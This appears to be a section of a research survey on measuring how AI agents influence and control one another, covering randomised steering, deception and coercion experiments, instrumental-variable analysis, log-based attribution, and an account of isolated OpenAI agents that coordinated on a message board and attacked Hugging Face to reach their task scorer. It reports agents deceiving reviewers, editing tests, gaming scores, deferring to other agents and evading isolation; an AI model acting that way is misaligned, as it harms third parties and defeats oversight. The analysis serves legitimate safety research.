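In the last setting, two agents did research on AI training methods and shared a forum. The researchers secretly told one agent to draw the other away from its assigned topic, using only its forum posts. Another language model judged how far the second agent's work had moved in the intended direction. The secret instruction made a substantial change of direction 21.36 percentage points more likely on average. The largest effect was 67 points, when Claude Opus 4.7 tried to influence Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 mini had no clear effect on any of the three models it tried to influence.

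This setting shows that one agent can influence another without an approval process or even direct messages. The size of the effect may depend on how long the agents work. In a small pilot with one pair of models, the second agent changed direction in 20% of runs with eight turns and 64% of runs with sixteen. Only 15 runs had eight turns, so these figures give a rough idea of how quickly influence builds up.

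### Instructions and attempts

An agent might not follow the researchers' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the review runs in which it was told to coerce. The 5.72 points therefore depend both on how willing the submitters were to coerce and on how well coercion worked when they tried it.

In another analysis, Smith and colleagues included only the review runs with an attempt and excluded those in which the submitter broke certain other rules. The estimates were 35.53 points for deception, 17.68 for persuasion and 14.96 for coercion.

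Such estimates can mislead because the submitter's behaviour determines which runs are counted. Suppose half of all proposals are borderline and the other half are hopeless. Without influence, a reviewer approves 40% of the borderline ones and none of the hopeless ones, or 20% overall. A submitter told to persuade the reviewer argues only for borderline proposals, and its arguments raise their chance of approval to 70%.

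The instruction then raises overall approval from 20% to 35%, an effect of 15 points. The attempts themselves raise approval by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. Comparing the runs that contain an attempt with all the baseline runs gives 70 − 20 = 50 points, which is too high because the runs with an attempt all involve borderline proposals, while the baseline runs also include other proposals. This comparison would give 40 − 20 = 20 points even if the arguments had no effect.

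Random assignment protects only the comparison between complete groups. In the study, the researchers kept 58% of the runs with instructions to deceive, 37% of those to persuade and 20% of those to coerce, but 91% of the baseline runs. Reviewers approved 28% of the proposals in the excluded persuasion runs, slightly more than in the included ones. The excluded runs were clearly unlike baseline runs, in which approval was rare.

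### Using the instruction as an instrument

An *instrumental variable* can sometimes recover the effect of an attempt without selecting runs. It is something that researchers assign at random and that changes whether an attempt happens, but has no other route to the outcome. Here the instrument is the instruction, and the estimate is

(effect of the instruction on approval) / (effect of the instruction on the chance of an attempt)

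In the example with borderline proposals, the instruction raises approval by 0.15 and the chance of an attempt by 0.5. Dividing gives 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, the correct answer of 30 points. This answer applies only to runs in which the submitter would make an attempt if instructed but not otherwise. It doesn't show what would happen if somebody forced the submitter to argue for a hopeless proposal.

Smith and colleagues calculated the following figures from all their usable review runs, again in percentage points:

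| Instruction | Effect of the instruction | Increase in attempts | Instrumental-variable estimate | Estimate from attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.4 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 34.3 |
| Persuade | 19.0 | 93.1 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Coerce | 5.9 | 61.6 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

For persuasion, all the estimates are close because nearly every submitter attempted it when told to. For coercion, the instrumental-variable estimate is lower than the estimate from only the runs with an attempt, which suggests that selecting those runs exaggerated the effect.

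The method assumes that the instruction never stops a submitter from making an attempt it would otherwise have made. Few baseline runs contained an attempt, so this is unlikely to matter much. The method also assumes that the instruction affects the reviewer only by causing an attempt, and this assumption fails. In runs where the submitter was instructed to deceive but made no false claim, approvals were still 18 points above the baseline. The extra chances to approve may explain part of this. The submitter may also have made claims that nobody could check, which the researchers didn't count as false.

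If the instruction caused all of this extra approval, correcting for it lowers the estimates to about 36 points for deception and about 6 for coercion, and leaves the estimate for persuasion unchanged. Four estimates for single pairs of models were above 100 points, which is impossible for a change in probability, although chance could explain three of them. The instrumental-variable figures are therefore best used as a check on the estimates from attempts only.

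Other evidence also suggests that threats had little effect of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in the review settings, while Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its runs, yet reviewers approved the two models' proposals equally often in the coercion runs. This comparison isn't randomised, and the models differ in other ways. Reviewers never gave a threat as their reason for approving, but this is weak evidence because an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its decision.

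### A reviewer with authority whose decision still moves

In all the review settings, only the reviewer can approve a proposal. The reviewer keeps this authority whatever the submitter does, but the submitter's actions still change its decisions. Under a causal test that ignored the rules of the system, the submitter would therefore have some control over the reviewer that is supposed to check it.

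This control is far from complete. Submitters instructed to deceive got approval in about 39% of runs, up 31 percentage points from about 8% when they presented the flawed proposal neutrally. Submitters could get a rejection about 92% of the time by presenting it neutrally. The earlier measure of steering uses the outcome that is harder to secure, which here is approval, so the submitters score about 0.39. A better strategy than the ones they used could raise this score.

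The reviewers also didn't know that the submitters had instructions to influence them. If the researchers had told the reviewers, they might have checked claims more carefully, and the effects might have been smaller, but the study didn't test this.

The experiment also doesn't show that agents seek this kind of influence without instructions. Submitters argued for their proposals in about 5% of baseline runs and never made threats, but the baseline instruction told them not to argue, and most of these runs ended after one reply. The low figures therefore don't show how submitters would behave on their own. To test this, researchers could give a submitter a reason to want approval without saying how to get it. The submitter would then have an instrumental control incentive on the reviewer's decision, and researchers could observe whether it acts on that incentive.

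### Why the rest of the interaction has to run again

Another kind of experiment takes less computation and starts from a recorded conversation. The researchers change one message, leave the rest of the record as it was, and ask the agent that received the message for its next action. This measures the agent's immediate response to the message, but can be very misleading about the message's total effect.

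Suppose a planner sends a worker one message every morning for ten days, and the worker always obeys. The first message is "deploy", and each later message recommends whatever the worker did the day before, so the worker deploys on all ten days. If we change the first message to "hold" but keep the other nine as recorded, only the first action changes. If we instead let the planner write the later messages again, it recommends "hold" every day, so all ten actions change.

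Replay can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose the worker needs to deploy a version only once, and the planner sends another order if the version isn't live by the evening. In the record, the planner gave the order on the first day and had no reason to repeat it. If we change that order to "hold" and replay the later messages unchanged, the version never goes live, whereas with a planner that can respond, it goes live a day late.

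In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of simple games in which each agent chose between two actions. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the agents exchanged a short message before each round. Such messages are called *cheap talk* because sending them doesn't reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Averaged over four small language models, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

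For the replays, Lorè and colleagues took recorded games with messages and removed only the partner's latest one. They then used the model's probabilities for its next action to calculate how often it would be expected to switch. The table gives the reduction in switching that messages produced under each method, in percentage points:

| Model | Latest message, in replay | All messages, in complete games |
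|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.9 | 83.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | 14.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 4.4 | 8.3 |

Messages changed Granite's complete games enormously but showed little effect in the replay. The two columns measure slightly different things. In the replay, the agent can still see a history that earlier messages helped to create. In complete games, both agents could send messages, and an agent's own messages may have made it more consistent. The complete games therefore show the effect of communication as a whole, not how much control one agent had over the other.

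As with the planner, the measured effect of a message in the replays depended on what replaced it. The partner's real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and by 21.1 points compared with irrelevant text that the researchers presented as the partner's message.

The researchers also removed one component of two models' internal activity each time the models chose an action, and let the games continue. At the most sensitive layer of Qwen, switching rose from 6% to 70%. Because every altered action became part of the history both agents saw, this *closed-loop* experiment captured the consequences for the whole game. But it changed how an agent processed what it read, not what its partner sent. The researchers didn't repeat the closed-loop test with a random component, so removing a different one might have had a similar effect.

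### Effects that depend on later interventions

Even when researchers let the interaction run, they have to decide whether to intervene again later. Suppose a planner can send a worker "stop" in the morning, in the afternoon, or both. One worker stops if it gets at least one of these messages, while a more stubborn worker stops only if it gets both. The effect of the morning message on whether the worker has stopped by the evening is:

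| Afternoon message | Worker that needs one "stop" | Worker that needs two |
|---|---|---|
| Never sent | 1 | 0 |
| Sent with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always sent | 0 | 1 |

All these values are correct, so we can't report the effect of the morning message without specifying what happens in the afternoon. We also can't add up the effects of separate messages to get the effect of a whole policy. For the worker that needs only one message, each message alone has an effect of 1, and sending both also has an effect of 1, not 2. For the stubborn worker, each message alone has no effect, but sending both has an effect of 1.

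Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, set out a general method for this problem. They randomise an intervention at every suitable point in a run, instead of once at the start. They then define the effect of intervening at one point, given the history h so far, as

b(h; π) = 𝔼[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

where Y is the final outcome, 1 and 0 mean intervening or not intervening now, and π is the rule for all later interventions. The rule could be to continue at random or to do nothing more. They also define a *policy gain*, which compares following a rule throughout the run with never intervening.

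These experiments mostly measure whether an agent completes its task, but the method would also work with a worker's action as the outcome. Engineers could randomise a planner's message each time it writes to the worker, and estimate how the message's effect on the worker's action varies with what has already happened. They would need only the agents' inputs and outputs.

One experiment comes close to testing whether one agent can control another. Sawarni and colleagues gave a coding agent, built on Qwen3.5 Flash, up to six attempts at a problem. After each of the first five failures, they randomly sent either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The encouraging message raised the chance of a violation by an estimated 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (95% interval 0.6 to 6.1) and 9.4 points after the fifth (2.9 to 15.9). The intervals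 overlap, so the true difference between the two effects could be small.

Part of the difference may come from later messages. If these stay random, an agent that gets a neutral note after its first failure and then fails four more times has a 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% chance of getting at least one encouraging message anyway. No messages follow the one sent after the fifth failure, so the comparison there is between sending that last message and not sending it.

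Randomising at every decision lets researchers estimate many effects from the same runs, but few runs will follow any particular policy from start to finish. With ten decisions and an even chance of intervening at each, only one run in 1,024 would have no interventions. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen without later interventions, or under another fixed policy, by using a statistical model of how the effects vary with the run's history. Such a model could still be wrong even though the interventions were assigned at random.

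Researchers tested the model on a simulated customer-service agent that used software tools to look up and change orders. A stronger language model reviewed some of the agent's proposed actions and could replace them. The researchers used the model they were testing to estimate how much each of nine review policies would improve the agent's success rate. Each policy reviewed every action of one kind. They then ran each policy 456 times to measure the improvement directly. The measured improvement fell within the model's 95% interval for eight of the nine policies. The model worked fairly well here, but running a policy is still the safer way to find out what it does when the agents or the task change.

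## Records of working systems and what they can show

For most working systems, engineers have only a log of what each agent wrote and did. Nobody has randomised a message or rerun a day with a different planner. Suppose the log shows that the planner sent "deploy" in the morning and the worker deployed in the afternoon. The worker may have obeyed, or it may have responded to the same test result as the planner without reading the message. The planner may also have predicted the deployment and sent a message to match, like Dahl's chameleon.

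A log may not contain enough information to show whether one agent controlled another. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that existing logs usually record each agent's own activity in detail, but record permissions and interactions between agents less consistently. A log that omits permissions also can't show who had authority.

Counting how often B acted after A wrote can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined a set of safety tests that plant harmful material in what agents read. Of the attacks that succeeded, 84.9% reached the agent through a response from an outside service. But the tests' designers had put the material there in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify, so the count doesn't show that agents trust services more than other sources. Similarly,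 a planner's messages may come before 85% of a worker's actions only because the planner wrote 85% of the messages.

### Timing and prediction

A more careful method asks whether A's past helps to predict what B does next. The economist Clive Granger proposed a test of this kind in 1969. A "Granger-causes" B if A's past improves a prediction that already uses B's own past. *Transfer entropy* measures the improvement in bits:

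transfer entropy from A to B = H(B now | B's past) − H(B now | B's past and A's past)

where H is the uncertainty that remains. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) notes that the two measures are equivalent for a standard linear model with normally distributed noise. Both correct for habit. If a worker deploys every Friday anyway, a planner that sends "deploy" every Friday gets no credit. Both also have a direction, since A may help to predict B without B helping to predict A.

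However, a planner's messages can help predict a worker's actions without affecting them. In the running example, if each version's test result is independent of the last, the transfer entropy is about 0.39 bits for the worker that responds to the planner's messages. It is higher, about 0.97 bits, for the worker that ignores the planner and reads the test result itself shortly after the planner does, even though the planner has no effect on that worker.

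If the log includes the test results, adding them to both sides of the comparison lowers both workers' scores to 0, because the planner's message always matches the test result.

Transfer entropy can also miss complete control. If a planner sends "deploy" and "hold" on alternate days and the worker always obeys, the worker's own past predicts its next action perfectly. The transfer entropy is therefore 0, although the total effect of each message is 1. *Consensus between Epistemic Agents is Difficult* (2022) calls Granger causality "misleadingly named".

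Researchers have adapted these measures to text. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses a language model to predict a person's next post, with and without another person's earlier posts. It describes the prediction without those posts as counterfactual, but withholding them changes only what the predicting model reads, not what the person read. *CASPIAN* (2026) calculates a version of transfer entropy from the logs of language-model teams in order to detect attacks that spread between agents. In its analysis of messages, influence means that one agent's message helps explain another's response. That may be enough to flag a suspicious pattern, but deciding which agent to shut down requires knowing what the others would do without it.

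### Copies of one model

Many AI agents may be copies of one model with similar prompts, which gives their behavior an unusual common cause. Suppose a company runs two copies side by side that cannot communicate. For half the year both copies are an old version of the model, which skips tests on 10% of tasks, and for the other half both are a new version, which skips them on 80%. The log doesn't record which version was running. The second copy skips its tests with probability 0.72 when the first skips them, but with probability only 0.23 when the first runs them.

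Forcing the first copy to run its tests would not change what the second does, so the total effect is 0. Replacing the new model with the old one would lower each copy's chance of skipping its tests by 70 percentage points. If the first copy always started a few minutes earlier, someone who looked only at the order of events might still mistake it for the leader.

The shared model isn't one of the agents, and usually only its developers can change it. To call one copy the leader, we need evidence that the others would have acted differently if that copy had acted differently and the model had stayed the same. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in debates between copies of one model. It measures a peer's influence by comparing what happens with the peer's message to what happens when the researchers delete it.

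Even then, the leader may be replaceable. If a copy took charge only because it started first, another copy would probably take charge in its absence and send similar orders. The orders could therefore have a large effect on the other agents even if that particular copy's presence made almost no difference. Engineers who removed it to break up the hierarchy might soon find another copy in its place.

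### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it had meant to keep isolated, but many of them began to communicate on an improvised message board. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

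The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, so they could trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them. But they had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and they relied heavily on another AI model to read the transcripts. They warn that this model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, so two of them could have the same idea without one influencing the other. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on July 9, and a second did so about five hours later. METR believes the second agent had the idea independently, because in its reasoning it described a problem with the board and considered introducing a new convention to solve it. The times alone would have suggested that it followed the first. Some hours later, an agent looked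 at a third agent's mailbox and explicitly copied it. The agent that started the board wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at once, apparently without realising how far its own messages had inspired them.

A shared model can also strengthen real influence. The agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests this may be because copies working on similar tasks already have much in common.

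Nobody had put any agent in charge, but some took on the role. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, as other agents became more prominent. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that came from this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true proportion could be from about 17% to 48%.

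The best evidence that this coordinator changed what other agents did, and didn't just assign them work, is a line of experiments that had largely stopped after the first day. The coordinator decided that the experiments mattered and appointed agents to continue them, and those agents recruited volunteers. Another agent might have revived the work later, but the pause makes it less likely that the volunteers would have done the same work at the same time without the coordinator.

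Several agents directed parts of the attack on Hugging Face, and the record doesn't support the claim that this coordinator, or any other single agent, led it. An AI model examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged their motives, with more than one tag allowed. It tagged 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 97 as seeking information about, or access to, the system that scored their tasks. The investigators didn't have time to check these tags carefully.

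Agents without an assignment may still have responded to other agents. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them reported a first success, but we can't tell how many would have joined without that report. The investigators' main set of transcripts covers only agents that used the board, so it has no comparison group. Adding agents that never found the board would only partly solve this, because the agents that found it had usually received impossible tasks and so had more reason to look for a way around the rules.

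The record is more convincing about specific information. If an agent reads a password on the board and then uses it, we can be nearly certain that it wouldn't have produced the same password by itself. We can therefore conclude, without an experiment, that its use of the password depended on somebody posting it. We can't conclude the same about an idea as obvious as a mailbox, because the agent might have thought of it by itself.

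The agents also developed rules for deferring to each other, including "hold" and "veto" messages. In one case, an agent asked the board for consent before emailing a stranger to request access to data. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first dropped the plan. But it had already worried that the email might be improper, so it might have dropped the plan even without the veto. Other agents ignored the rules or followed them only in form. One allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky step and then went ahead, and another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite its "hold".

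Deference is easier to recognise when it harms the deferring agent's own goals. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it appears to have decided to run the experiment. This resembles the earlier test in which a supervisor and a worker want different things. But the agent also thought its chances were already poor and the result would be valuable to many others, so either persuasion or obedience could explain its decision.

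OpenAI had given none of these agents authority over the others, but the agents recognised some rights among themselves, such as an owner's right to approve changes to a shared file. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. A signature can show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender had any right to give orders.

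Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, creating a rough natural experiment. By then, all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but this could also have been because many of the agents they had been directing had stopped too, or because the attack had produced little that the agents could use. We therefore can't tell what losing only the coordinators would have done.

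### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Other research tries to identify which agent in a team caused a task to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents.

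Although the definition is counterfactual, three experts labelled the failures by studying the logs, not by correcting the mistakes and rerunning the systems. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the experts' judgement about what would have happened.

GPT-4o identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at identifying the right step when it read one step at a time, but was correct in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The methods were more useful when applied to many failures together. In the one system with enough logs to compare, all three methods the researchers tried correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors.

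Part of the difficulty is that Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and inputs. They point out that a list of outputs shows the order of events, but not what information each agent had when it made its decision. Their best method for reading logs did much better with the full record:

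| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The method in the last row could also rerun the system from a suspected step to test what would have happened. This improved its answers in only about two cases for the agent and seven for the step. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

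The two datasets can attribute the same failure to different agents. Suppose a planner wrongly orders a deployment, and a checker whose job is to catch such errors lets it through. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the failure. Zhang and colleagues would choose the planner, because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would choose the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Their choice depends on the agents' assigned duties as well as on cause and effect.

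Neither answer identifies the agent in control. A worker can ruin a task without influencing any other agent, and a planner that the other agents all obey may make no mistakes.

### What replay assumes

Replay comes closer to the causal definition because it changes a step and runs the system again. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3 that keeps the history up to a decision fixed, samples different messages from one agent, and compares how well the task goes afterwards. The same method would measure control if engineers recorded another agent's actions instead of the task's success.

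As with other experiments on language models, one run isn't enough. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. Suppose a task fails 80% of the time whatever happens at a certain step. Five reruns with different replacements would still have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of producing at least one success, and the step would then be wrongly counted as responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the distribution of outcomes over repeated runs, but its tests used only artificial systems with known causes.

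A replacement that makes the task succeed also doesn't necessarily show what went wrong. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by how much they improve the success rate in replay, acknowledges that an effective intervention may not be at the earliest cause. If a worker could have saved a task by refusing a planner's bad order, changing the worker's action would work even though the problem started with the order.

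Replay also assumes that the restored system matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They chose actions by a fixed rule so that a language model would not add variation. The five copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. Engineers who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the error. The final score never changed in this test, so such errors may not always matter.

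Changing what an agent reads without changing the world to match can also create a combination that wouldn't normally occur. Suppose a planner's "deploy" message has already put a version live, and engineers then change it to "hold" in the worker's history but leave the version live. As in the earlier replays, the worker's response doesn't show the message's total effect.

In principle, engineers could replay the July incident without one coordinator's assignments and see what the other agents did. But OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the agents and restricted access to it, so the investigators couldn't run it. A replay would also need copies of the message board and of the Hugging Face systems as they were at the time, and about 1,200 agents would have to respond to each other again.
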